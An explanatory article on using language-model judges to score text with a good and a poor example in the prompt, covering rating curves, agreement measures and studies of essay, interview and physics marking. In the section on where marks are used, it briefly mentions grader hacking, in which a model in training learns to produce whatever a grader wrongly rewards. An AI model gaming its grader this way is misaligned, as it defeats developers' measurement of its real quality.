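# Whether one ideal and one poor example make a language model's scores reliable

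## How a judge prompt with a good and a poor example works

A language-model judge is a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, that assesses text. In the simplest setup, a program sends the model a question, an answer and a request for a score, then extracts the score from the reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives a typical prompt that tells the judge to rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, write out its reasoning, and finish with a whole number. Researchers call this pointwise scoring because the judge scores one item at a time. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers.

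People who write pointwise prompts often include two examples before the item to be scored, an excellent one with a high score and a poor one with a low score. They use the prompt to have a model score every item in a collection, then rank the items by score. Finding out whether the ranking is reliable mostly requires testing, but part of the answer can be worked out from what two examples can show about a ten-point scale.

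### The prompt

A two-example prompt for marking short explanations in school science might run as follows.

```
You are marking short explanations written by school pupils.
Consider accuracy, clarity and completeness.

EXCELLENT EXAMPLE
Task: Explain why ice floats on water.
Text: Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the
liquid around it. A floating block sinks only until it has pushed
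aside its own weight of water, which leaves about a tenth of the
ice above the surface.
Mark: 10 out of 10

POOR EXAMPLE
Task: Explain why the sky is blue.
Text: The sky is blue because it reflects the sea.
Mark: 1 out of 10

TEXT TO MARK
Task: Explain why the Earth has seasons.
Text: The Earth is tilted, so each half gets more sun for part of
the year.

Give a short reason for your judgement. Then give a mark from 1 to
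10, as a whole number, and write nothing after it.
```

The pupil's sentence about the seasons is correct but has little detail. It is better than the sentence about the sky and worse than the passage about ice, so a teacher could defend a 5 or an 8.

Adding a few worked examples to a prompt is called few-shot prompting, and using none is called zero-shot prompting. The examples are only text in the prompt and don't change the model's parameters. In an ordinary set-up the model also retains nothing between calls, so the program sends the same two examples with every item. Scoring a thousand explanations therefore takes a thousand separate calls, and in each one the judge scores a single explanation using the two examples, without access to the other explanations.

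Published prompts and advice follow the same pattern. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added one or two scored examples to the standard prompt of RewardBench 2, a test set for judges. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, recommends examples of "great, fair, and poor answers", which adds a middle case. Scales also vary, and the judge in *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, marks from 0 to 4. The judge's prompt contains scoring rules, a fixed input and output format, and several rating examples.

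### Where the marks go

A chatbot benchmark may contain thousands of open-ended answers that no simple program can check, so a judge grades them in place of people. Lail and Markham also describe companies that use judges to test a product before release and to monitor it afterward for falling quality or policy breaches.

Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's graders, a service the company is now withdrawing, return a number between 0 and 1 for this purpose. Scoring errors can do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards. OpenAI calls this grader hacking and suggests checking for it by comparing the grader's scores for the model with those from human experts.

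The third use is sorting large collections. Marking a thousand job applications one at a time takes a thousand calls to the judge, while comparing every pair would take 499,500. Often there is no second text to compare, which is one reason Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, consider pointwise scoring more practical for industry. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematical reasoning, argues that grading against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and giving feedback to students both require a score that is meaningful by itself, not just a place in a ranking.

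### Scored examples and reference answers

The passage about ice in the prompt above is a scored example, which is a sample text with a mark attached. It answers a different question from the pupil's. A reference answer is a model answer to the same question as the pupil's, so here it would be a good explanation of the seasons.

A reference answer gives the judge subject matter. If it mentions the height of the sun and the length of the day, the judge can check whether the pupil mentioned them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends reference answers for factual tasks in which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. But a reference answer alone doesn't show how many marks to deduct for an omission. A scored example provides a standard of marking, though the explanation of floating ice doesn't help a judge that has the astronomy wrong.

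In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately. One of their prompts included a single strong answer to the question at hand, written by another model. Another opened with three, five or seven solved cases, each with the correct verdict. The cases had verdicts instead of the marks a pointwise prompt would use because the judges compared pairs of answers. Applying a result from one design to the other would require further evidence.

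Some prompts combine a reference answer with a scored example. The template that Li and colleagues adapted includes a reference answer to the same question, labelled as worth 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the judge has both the subject matter and one fixed point on the scale. The two also overlap in essay marking and job interviews when every candidate answers the same question. An excellent answer from one candidate can then serve as a reference answer for all the others, so an improvement in the marks could come from either its content or the fixed point it sets on the scale.

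### What two examples fix and what they leave open

The instruction "Rate from 1 to 10" does not define a 10, so one judge may keep it for publishable prose while another gives it to any answer without errors. Lail and Markham add scored examples for this reason. A concrete case with a mark should anchor the judge's scale, so that it drifts less from one question to the next. A good and a poor example give the judge a reference at both ends of the scale, whereas a single example fixes only one point. *MM-OPERA* uses several examples for a further reason, which is that a judge with only one tends to repeat the same marks.

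The middle is another matter. Let *q* stand for the true quality of an item, from 0 for the poor example to 1 for the excellent one, and suppose that the judge turns quality into a mark by the rule

mark = 1 + 9*q*^*g*

where *g* is a positive number that describes how generous or severe the judge is between the ends. When *q* is 0 the mark is 1, and when *q* is 1 the mark is 10, whatever the value of *g*. Both examples therefore fit every such judge perfectly. The items in between do not get the same marks at all:

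| Judge | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.75 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous (*g* = 0.5) | 1 | 5.50 | 7.36 | 8.79 | 10 |
| Even (*g* = 1) | 1 | 3.25 | 5.50 | 7.75 | 10 |
| Severe (*g* = 2) | 1 | 1.56 | 3.25 | 6.06 | 10 |

An item of middling quality (*q* = 0.5) gets about 7.4 from the generous judge, 5.5 from the even one and 3.25 from the severe one. A minimum mark of 7 would admit items above *q* = 0.44 with the generous judge, 0.67 with the even one and 0.82 with the severe one. A third example from the middle of the range, such as the "fair" answer that OpenAI recommends, would considerably narrow the set of possible curves.

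The formula is an illustration, but its shape has a basis in psychology. In perception research, a "rating curve" is the function that links a physical quantity to the rating people give it. *Certainty in Categorical Judgment of Size* describes this curve as a power law with an exponent close to one for a variety of stimuli. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, fitted power-law curves to language models' ratings of how it would feel to win or lose money. They had the models rate outcomes separately, each in its own prompt, and jointly, all together in a list. A two-example prompt is a form of separate rating, except that the same two examples accompany every item.

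The value of *g* need not affect a ranking. Each curve rises from 1 to 10, so a better item always gets a higher mark than a worse one if the judge applies the same curve to both. But suppose the judge marks a long, fluent answer of quality 0.5 on the generous curve and a terse answer of quality 0.8 on the severe one. The first gets 7.4 and the second 6.8, so the worse answer ranks higher. This could realistically happen, since Jayarao and colleagues include a preference for longer answers among the common biases of judges. The two examples don't prevent it, because both curves pass through both of them.

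Rounding the scores erases some of the ranking even when the curve stays the same. If the generous judge must give whole numbers, every item above *q* = 0.89 gets a 10, so the best items in the collection tie.

Human raters have a similar freedom in the middle of a scale. The classic account is the psychologist Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory, from 1965. *Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that people form rating categories by a compromise between the range of the items and how the items are distributed within that range. The theory expresses this compromise as a weighted average of how far along the range an item lies and what share of the other items it outranks. The two often carry about equal weight.

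Suppose six items have qualities 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The item at 0.5 lies halfway along the range and outranks four of the other five, so its average is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, which is 6.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the items at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are replaced by items at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the item at 0.5 outranks only one of the other five. Its mark drops to 4.15, although its quality and the ends of the range haven't changed.

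A two-example prompt gives the judge the range but almost no information about the distribution. The judge could space its marks evenly between the ends, which would correspond to *g* = 1. Zhang and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind, which assigns the highest and lowest items in a small sample to the top and bottom categories and places the rest at equal steps between them. But the prompt about school science does not ask for equal steps, and few people who write such prompts could say what an equal step in the quality of an explanation would be.

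### Repeatability, agreement and order

"Reliable" can mean that a judge gives the same item the same mark when the prompt is unchanged (repeatability), that its marks closely match those of human graders (agreement), or that it ranks items in the right order. A judge can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, a judge that gives every text a 7 is perfectly repeatable, but its marks can't rank the texts or reflect differences in the marks human graders give.

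A judge may give the same text different marks on different calls because language models normally produce text with some randomness. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token according to them. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them, as the programming tutorial site Real Python explains. Suppose that only 7 and 8 are plausible marks for some text, and that the score for 7 is one unit higher. At temperature 1 the judge will answer 7 in 73% of calls and 8 in the rest. Halving the temperature raises the share of 7s to 88%, and doubling it lowers the share to 62%. If the prompt asks for a reason before the mark, as the one above does, chance differences in the wording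 of the reason can also change the mark.

Real Python warns that a model's output is not fully repeatable even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose the token with the highest score. Many users cannot choose this setting anyway. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the temperature setting out, and OpenAI's graders do not accept changes to it on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. It is safer to follow Lail and Markham and think of a judge as a spread of possible marks, from which each call draws one.

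For agreement, a common measure on ordered scales is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It compares the differences between the two graders' marks with the differences that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference, item by item) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Squaring the differences makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. A QWK of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a teacher gives three essays 2, 5 and 8, and the judge gives them 4, 7 and 10. The judge is two marks too high each time, so the average squared difference is 4. The chance level is the average squared difference when each of the teacher's marks is paired with each of the judge's. Those nine squared differences add up to 144, so their average is 16. QWK is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75.

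Spearman correlation measures order. It replaces each mark with its rank and asks how well the two sets of ranks match. When there are no ties,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of items. The value runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relationship, to −1 for the exact reverse. In the essay example the teacher and the judge rank the three essays identically, every rank difference is 0, and the correlation is 1. A person who only wants to know which essay is best has lost nothing by the judge's generosity. A school with a pass mark of 4 has passed an essay that the teacher failed.

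The opposite case does more harm to a ranking. Suppose the teacher gives four essays 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the judge gives the same essays 2, 1, 10 and 9. Each mark is off by one point, and QWK is 0.97, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.6 and the judge ranks the wrong essay first. OpenAI's guide advises developers to check for this by testing whether the grader's scores put answers in the same order as experts already have.

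## Essays: early tests with one low and one high example

Essay marking suited early tests of two-example prompts because large public collections of essays already had marks from human raters. Researchers could add examples to a prompt and check whether a model's marks moved closer to the human ones. Three studies from 2024 did this with GPT-3.5, early versions of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model marks, but the experiments still help show which features of the examples can change a mark.

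### Agreement with human raters

Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, tested a prompt close to the one in the school-science illustration. Their essays came from ASAP, a collection of about 13,000 pieces by pupils in grades 7 to 10. One task was a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers, and the other was a story about patience. Human raters marked the letters from 1 to 6 and the stories from 0 to 15. With no examples, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) marked much more harshly than the human raters, averaging 1.9 on the letters to their 4.3, and 2.1 on the stories to their 8.0.

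Kundu and Barbosa then took 100 letters, 20 at each mark from 2 to 6, and 200 stories, 20 at each mark from 3 to 12. Before each essay to be marked, they showed ChatGPT one higher-scoring and one lower-scoring essay on the same task. Llama 2 got only one example because it stopped responding when prompts grew past about 2,500 tokens. The table gives the Pearson correlation with each human rater before and after the examples were added. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, so, like Spearman correlation, it doesn't change if one marker is uniformly harsher.

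| Judge | Letters, rater 1 | Letters, rater 2 | Stories, rater 1 | Stories, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples → two | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 | 0.28 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.47 |
| Llama 2, no examples → one | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.71 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.51 → 0.56 |

ChatGPT's gain is large, and the choice of 100 letters is unlikely to explain it. But it was measured with only one pair of examples for each task, which Kundu and Barbosa picked by hand to align with human scores. Someone who uses two essays without selecting them this way may see a smaller gain. Llama's single example lowered the correlation on the letters and raised it slightly on the stories.

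The "high" examples were also only about average, with human marks of 4 out of 6 for the letter and 8 out of 15 for the story. The low examples had marks of 1 and 4 respectively. ChatGPT therefore saw nothing from the top of the scale. Each pair showed it what mark an average essay should get, which an ideal example and a poor one would not.

Each example also came with a paragraph explaining its mark, which may account for part of the gain. When Kundu and Barbosa showed ChatGPT no examples but told it which school grade the pupils were in, its correlation with the first rater also rose, from 0.28 to 0.37 on the stories and from 0.36 to 0.40 on the letters.

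All these correlations would probably be lower in an ordinary set of essays, because the samples held as many very good and very weak essays as middling ones, and essays that differ a lot are easier to rank. Without examples, ChatGPT's scores had a correlation with the first rater's of 0.36 on the 100 sampled letters but only 0.23 on all 1,783.

Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, used essays from both ends of the scale as examples. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to score essays from all eight ASAP tasks. For prompts with several examples, they chose essays with the best and worst marks first, then those with marks in between, including as many as fit within 5,120 characters. Their one-example prompt used an essay with a medium mark. Every example included a written reason for its mark.

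Average QWK across the tasks was 0.517 with no examples, 0.540 with one medium example and 0.538 with several, so adding the best and worst essays did no better than a single medium one. Training mattered much more than the choice of examples, since a model that other researchers had trained on ASAP essays reached 0.794.

On two of the tasks, the essays and reasons were so long that only two examples fitted, presumably one from each end. Agreement fell below the zero-shot level on both, from 0.615 to 0.586 and from 0.481 to 0.297. On the other six tasks, which had three to eight examples, agreement always rose, by 0.06 on average. This is weak evidence that a best-and-worst pair needs an example in the middle, because the task with the large drop did even worse with one medium example (0.233). The length of the text may have been the real problem for such a small model.

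### Order and balance

Neither study varied the order of the examples. Kundu and Barbosa put the better essay first and the poor one last, an order that might by itself lower the marks. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave reason to suspect this in *Calibrate Before Use*, where they found that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, favoured answers near the end of the prompt (recency bias). The model also favoured whichever answer was most frequent among the examples (majority-label bias).

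The last example's label could influence GPT-3 more than the most common label did. In a test where the model had to label texts as positive or negative, three-quarters of the examples were positive but the last was negative, and GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the new texts negative. Majority-label bias, the tendency to favor the most common label in the examples, also explained why accuracy often dropped when the researchers went from no examples to one, because the model frequently repeated the single example's label.

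With one good and one poor example, neither mark appears more often than the other, but one example still has to come last, so recency bias remains possible. Label balance comes up again below with yes/no judges of video answers.

In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) looked for both biases in essay scores. The study used 72 essays from TOEFL11, a collection of essays by English learners that experts had rated high, medium or low. It included three essays at each level for each of eight topics. The June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored the essays at temperature 0.

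Yoshida tested every sequence of one, two or three example essays, where each example was high (H), medium (M) or low (L). There are three sequences with one example, nine with two (HH, HM, HL and so on) and 27 with three, for a total of 39. The nine pairs include both HL, the order in the school-science prompt, and LH. Yoshida wrote three prompts for each sequence, using different sets of example essays, and added one prompt without examples, which makes 118 prompts. The paper's abstract gives 119, but the paper reports 50,976 ratings, which is 118 prompts times 72 essays times six models.

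The judges marked on a five-point scale, and the high, medium and low examples had marks of 4, 3 and 2. Yoshida chose these marks after a pilot in which GPT-3.5 marked 200 essays, and agreement was better on average with 4, 3 and 2 than with 5, 3 and 1.

To separate the two biases, Yoshida fitted a regression to the marks that each essay received:

score ÷ 5 = constant + effects of the number of H, M and L examples + effects of H, M or L coming last

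The two effects can be separated because some prompts differ in only one respect. HLH and HHL contain the same mix of marks but end differently, so a consistent gap between them suggests a recency effect. LLH and HHH both end with a high example but differ in their mix, so a gap between them suggests an effect of the balance of marks. A second regression used the same approach to test whether the examples' marks and order affected agreement with the experts, measured by QWK.

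The regressions used only the prompts with three examples, because the shorter ones offered too few combinations. The results for HL and LH must therefore be inferred from longer sequences.

### The size of the order effect

The order of the examples affected the marks more than their balance did, and it affected GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. All three versions of GPT-3.5 gave higher marks when a high example came last and lower marks when a low one did. These effects were highly statistically significant, but with this many ratings even a tiny effect can be, so the coefficients need converting into marks to show how large the effects were.

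Yoshida standardised the variables, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. A high example comes last in a third of the prompts, so the standard deviation of that variable is about 0.47. For the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the coefficients are 0.0136 for a high example in last place and −0.0173 for a low one, a gap of 0.0309. Dividing this gap by 0.47 and multiplying by 5, to return to the five-point scale, gives 0.33 of a mark. The table uses this conversion for every model.

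| Model | Change in average mark when H comes last instead of L | Change in QWK |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | +0.27 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | +0.33 | +0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | +0.38 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

For GPT-3.5 this is a moderate effect. The average would rise by 0.33 if one essay in three gained a whole mark and the rest stayed the same. This could alter the ranking, because an essay that gained a mark could catch up with or overtake one that didn't, whereas raising every score equally would leave the ranking unchanged. The averages don't show whether the scores rose evenly, and Yoshida reported agreement but no measure of rank order.

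Which example comes last has a negligible effect on GPT-4's scores, even where the effect was statistically significant. In the June 2023 version, the coefficient for placing a low example last was significant at the 1% level, but scores differed by only a seventeenth of a mark between prompts that ended with a high example and prompts that ended with a low one.

The balance of high and low examples had little effect on any model's marks. Replacing one low example with a high one, while keeping the last example the same, changed the average mark by less than 0.07. With the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the average fell, whereas a bias toward the most frequent mark would have raised it. Yoshida still counts this as majority-label bias, using the term for any effect of the number of examples at each level.

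No order of examples gave the best agreement with the experts' marks in every model. Ending with a low example improved agreement for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but reduced it for the November version. Yoshida suggests that the effect depends on how a model marks without examples. The June version was too generous, so ending with a low example brought its marks down toward the experts', whereas the November version was already too severe. This explanation doesn't fit all the results, as the paper acknowledges, but it implies that an order tuned on one model may not suit another.

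Whether examples helped at all also depended on the model version. The two later versions of GPT-3.5 did better with most sets of examples than with none, while the January 2024 version of GPT-4 agreed best with the experts with no examples. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest average agreement of the six versions, and its agreement varied least from one set of examples to another.

Two details limit how far these figures apply to other prompts. Yoshida's template put the essay to be marked before the rubric and the examples, so the final example came just before the instruction on how to write the rating. In the school-science prompt, the pupil's text comes after both examples, and their order might matter less there. The examples' marks and order also explained only 20 to 24% of the variation in GPT-3.5's scores for a given essay. Much of the rest presumably came from the choice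 of example essays, which the regression did not measure.

### Newer essay tests

Recent essay studies have mostly used more than two examples, and their results suggest that examples change how a model uses the scale. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 was the best model tested. Its early grades ranged only from 2 to 4, on a scale where 1 is the top grade, and it never awarded a 1 without few-shot examples.

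Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, found that giving a judge marks alone improves its scoring less than giving it marks with reasons. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, score 500 stories from each of grades 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 4. QWK was about 0.63 in each grade with no examples. Five examples on the same task, one for each mark, raised it to about 0.70. The ranking of the stories improved less, with Spearman correlation rising by under 0.05.

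The researchers then wrote a longer prompt that spelled out the skill, the task and what counts as evidence for a mark. It included the same five essays, each followed by an analysis of why it had earned its mark. QWK rose to between 0.81 and 0.89, and Spearman correlation to between 0.83 and 0.89. The longer prompt without any examples reached a QWK of only 0.68 to 0.73, so most of the improvement came with the explained examples. Those examples improved the longer prompt's results roughly twice as much as the bare examples had improved the short one's.

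Bare examples also left the marks bunched in the middle. When human raters gave a story a 3 or a 4, the judge more often gave it a 2 than the correct mark, even though its prompt included an example of each. A ranking based on those scores would tie many of the best stories with mediocre ones.

Examples can bring models' marks close to human ones without improving how the models rank the scripts. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 55 scripts of short physics essays out of 100. They compared the models' average mark for each script with the average from five human markers. Without guidance, the two differed by 13.4 points on average, and a marking scheme reduced this only to 12.9. Adding five example scripts, spread from the 5th to the 95th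 percentile of human marks, reduced it to 3.2. The Spearman correlation was 0.09 without guidance and 0.03 with the scheme and examples, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

The human markers hardly agreed on an order either. The average correlation between pairs of them was 0.05, so the models had little to match except the general level of the marks. A rough calculation from the spread of the human marks suggests that a judge that gave every script the human average would have missed by only two or three points. By contrast, two trained raters agreed closely on the stories that Xiong and colleagues used, with a QWK of 0.94 to 0.96. This gave a stable human order to recover, and the explained examples improved the ranking as well as the marks.

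## Interview answers: low, medium and high examples compared

In Yoshida's analysis, the effect of using a good and a poor example together has to be inferred from longer prompts. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) measured it directly on interview answers in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, comparing one poor example, one good example, both, and both plus a middling answer.

In a multiple mini-interview, candidates respond to a series of short scenarios meant to show qualities such as empathy and ethical judgement. The data were 1,001 answers from admissions to university healthcare courses, covering four scenarios, including consoling a grieving friend and settling a conflict in a team. Human assessors marked the answers from 1 to 7 on each criterion. The judge marked nine criteria, because the researchers left out the one on non-verbal communication. The candidates had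 already passed a screening, and 85% of the human marks were a 4, 5 or 6. The assessors had watched the candidates on video, whereas the judge received only an automatic transcript, so it lacked some of the evidence behind the human marks.

The main judge was Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, which did better than the two smaller Llama models the researchers also tried. They prompted the judge to give all nine marks at once, without explanations. The low, medium and high examples came from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the training answers, each shown with its nine marks. The examples were answers to the same question as the candidate's, so a high example could also work as a reference answer.

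"Low" here means low for this group. Marks for the scenario about the grieving friend averaged 5.2 and had a standard deviation of about 1, so an answer at the 5th percentile probably had marks of about 3 or 4. An ideal answer paired with a truly bad one would cover more of the scale.

### Results for each mix

The table gives the results for the grieving-friend scenario, averaged over the nine criteria. L, M and H stand for low, medium and high examples. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's mark and the human one, so lower is better.

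| Examples in the prompt | QWK | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 1.44 |
| L | 0.278 | 1.25 |
| M | 0.263 | 1.23 |
| H | 0.257 | 1.22 |
| L, L | 0.316 | 1.24 |
| L, H | 0.311 | 1.23 |
| L, M | 0.310 | 1.27 |
| M, M | 0.294 | 1.37 |
| M, H | 0.283 | 1.23 |
| H, H | 0.262 | 1.35 |
| L, M, H | 0.363 | 1.17 |
| L, L, M | 0.336 | 1.21 |
| L, M, M | 0.332 | 1.19 |
| L, L, L | 0.329 | 1.18 |
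| L, L, H | 0.325 | 1.19 |
| L, H, H | 0.313 | 1.22 |
| M, M, H | 0.309 | 1.19 |
| M, M, M | 0.299 | 1.17 |
| M, H, H | 0.298 | 1.25 |
| H, H, H | 0.280 | 1.27 |
| L, L, M, H | 0.329 | 1.16 |
| L, L, L, L | 0.274 | 1.23 |
| M, M, M, M | 0.250 | 1.24 |
| H, H, H, H | 0.212 | 1.45 |

All of these figures come from one scenario, and Huynh and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If the 1,001 answers were spread evenly over the four scenarios, this one had about 250. A correlation of 0.3 measured on 250 answers has a standard error of about 0.06. The difference between two prompts is probably less uncertain, since both were used to score the same answers and the figures are averages over nine criteria, but gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 still mean little. The best of 24 prompts probably also owes part of its lead to luck.

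The squared errors barely differ between the mixes. Going by the published averages and standard deviations, a judge that gave every candidate a 5 on every criterion would have had an error of about 1.06, lower than that of any prompt in the table, but a QWK of 0. When most human marks lie within a point of 5, a judge can keep its error low by giving marks near 5, so QWK is more useful for telling candidates apart.

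### The contribution of the low example

Huynh and colleagues conclude that examples from only one end of the scale gave poorer results. The judge marked too generously without examples. In their view, high examples reinforced this tendency, and low examples did not show the judge where the top of the scale was.

The table supports this for high examples but not clearly for low ones. Two low examples gave a QWK of 0.316, about the same as the low–high pair (0.311). Three low examples (0.329) did slightly better than one low and two high (0.313). Only the set of low, medium and high examples scored noticeably higher than three low ones, and even that lead of 0.034 is uncertain.

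More consistently, for any given number of examples, every mix with a low example had a higher QWK than every mix without one. Adding a high example to a single low one raised QWK from 0.278 to 0.311, but adding a second low one raised it as much, so in this scenario the high example had no advantage over another low one. The study of chatbot answers discussed below makes a similar comparison on a different task.

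Low examples probably helped because the judge was too generous. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) cites earlier signs of the same weakness in language models, which failed too few answers and put too few in the bottom half of the scale. A low example shows such a judge an answer that deserves a mark it rarely gives. A low example might therefore do less for a judge that is already too harsh, as ChatGPT was on the school essays that Kundu and Barbosa used, so a judge's marks should be compared with some human ones before examples are chosen for it.

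If the examples had only made the judge less generous by the same amount for everyone, the ranking would not have changed. The published figures allow a rough check. Rearranging the formula for QWK gives the squared error expected by chance:

chance error = mean squared error / (1 − QWK)

With no examples this is 1.44/0.785, or 1.83, which is 0.39 above the actual error. With low, medium and high examples it is 1.17/0.637, or 1.84, which is 0.67 above the actual error. This gap equals twice the covariance between the judge's marks and the human ones, so raising or lowering all the judge's marks by the same amount would not change it. The examples therefore did more than make the judge uniformly less generous. With only the low and high examples the gap was 0.56, a little over halfway between the gap with no examples and the gap with all three.

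A larger covariance doesn't prove a better ranking, because covariance also grows when the judge keeps candidates in the same order but spaces its marks more widely. Huynh and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, which would show whether the ranking improved.

### A medium example as the third

Adding a medium example to the low–high pair raised QWK from 0.311 to 0.363. Adding a second low example instead raised it only to 0.325, and a second high example only to 0.313. All three prompts had three examples, so the number of examples alone can't explain the larger gain from the medium one.

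The medium example had no such advantage in smaller sets. By itself it gave 0.263, less than a low example, and the low–medium pair was no better than the low–high pair. Both pairs gave about 0.31, and adding the missing level to either one raised the result to 0.363, the best of all.

This fits the earlier argument that a middle example narrows the set of possible rating curves, and in these interviews it narrowed them in the range where most candidates fell. A collection with many excellent answers and few average ones might benefit more from an extra example near the top, but Huynh and colleagues did not test this.

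In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, a fixed set of the best, the most average and the worst exam for each task raised the QWK of Llama 3.3's final grades from 0.29 to 0.46. The researchers did not test the best and worst exams without the average one, so the result supports using all three but doesn't show how much the average exam contributed.

Huynh and colleagues also tried their low, medium and high examples on two of the ASAP essay tasks, using a newer model, Llama 4 Maverick. Removing the examples lowered QWK from 0.638 to 0.508 on stories about patience and from 0.663 to 0.503 on stories about laughter. They again compared three examples with none and did not test a pair.

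### More than three examples

A fourth example made the interview marks worse. When the researchers added a second low example to the full set, QWK fell from 0.363 to 0.329, although this set had the lowest squared error in the table. The other three sets of four repeated a single level, and each did worse than three examples of that level, with four high examples doing no better than none. Huynh and colleagues say results also got worse with five examples, but they give no figures.

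They noticed that with four or more examples, the judge's marks moved heavily toward the last example's mark, the same recency bias that Yoshida measured in GPT-3.5. The Austrian researchers saw something similar when Llama 3.3 graded example exams in turn and received the correct grade after each guess. With five exams, one for each grade, its later grades were too low when the examples ran from best to worst and too high when the order was reversed. The five-exam version had a QWK of only 0.25 for the final grade, compared with 0.40 when the best, average and worst exams were shown in the same way. These were single runs on about a hundred exams, each graded by one person, so the gap may be partly chance.

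Neither result shows that three examples is a general limit. Both studies used long texts and older Llama models. In the essay study by Xiong and colleagues, five examples with explanations brought a large improvement.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, compared giving a judge model zero, two, four and eight example answers, and found that eight worked best. The judge, Cohere's Command A, scored advice in English, Hindi, Chinese and Hebrew from 1 to 5. The examples carried no marks, so they showed what answers could look like but not what score each deserved. Instead of using human marks as the correct scores, Jain and Chopra had another model write five answers to each question, one for each quality level, and treated the requested level as correct. The result therefore shows that the judge got better at recovering the requested levels, and answers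 written to those levels probably differ more clearly than five ordinary answers would.

Using many more examples can make a model's scores more repeatable. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score 200 answers to school mathematics problems twice on a scale of 1 to 10, with up to 512 scored examples in the prompt.

| Scored examples | Answers with the same mark both times, out of 200 |
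|---|---|
| 0 | 88 |
| 1 | 82 |
| 2 | 86 |
| 4 | 92 |
| 8 | 109 |
| 16 | 137 |
| 64 | 143 |
| 512 | 143 |

Two examples did not improve repeatability, and nearly all of the improvement came between four examples and sixteen. Song and colleagues picked the examples at random, so two examples may well have had similar marks. Deliberately pairing a good example with a poor one could have a different effect.

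The improvement at sixteen examples may also have come from GPT-4o giving 9s more often, which would make its marks more repeatable but less able to distinguish between answers. GPT-4o had produced the marks and reasons in the examples, and with a similar prompt it gave half of a larger set of such answers a 9. A prompt with sixteen of its own evaluations would therefore probably contain many 9s. Song and colleagues did not compare the marks with human ones. They had GPT-4o compare its own evaluations, and it preferred those written with many examples, but that is weak evidence of accuracy.

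This effect seems to have required the marks and reasons. When Song and colleagues kept one scored example and added up to 512 unscored ones, between 87 and 105 of the 200 marks repeated, with no steady rise. This doesn't contradict Jain and Chopra, who measured how close the scores came to the intended levels, not whether the scores repeated.

### Fixed and retrieved examples

A program can look up marked answers that resemble the one it is about to grade, instead of using the same examples for everyone. It usually does this with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.

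Retrieval did worse on the interviews than the fixed set of low, medium and high examples, which gave a QWK of 0.363. Showing the judge the three most similar answers gave 0.292, close to the 0.299 for three medium examples. This makes sense because most of the available answers had similar marks. If 85% of marks are a 4, 5 or 6 and similarity has no connection with the mark, three retrieved answers will all fall in that band about 61% of the time. Adding one retrieved answer to the fixed set gave 0.305. The best version of retrieval, which gave 0.329, replaced the fixed example nearest in score to the retrieved answer.

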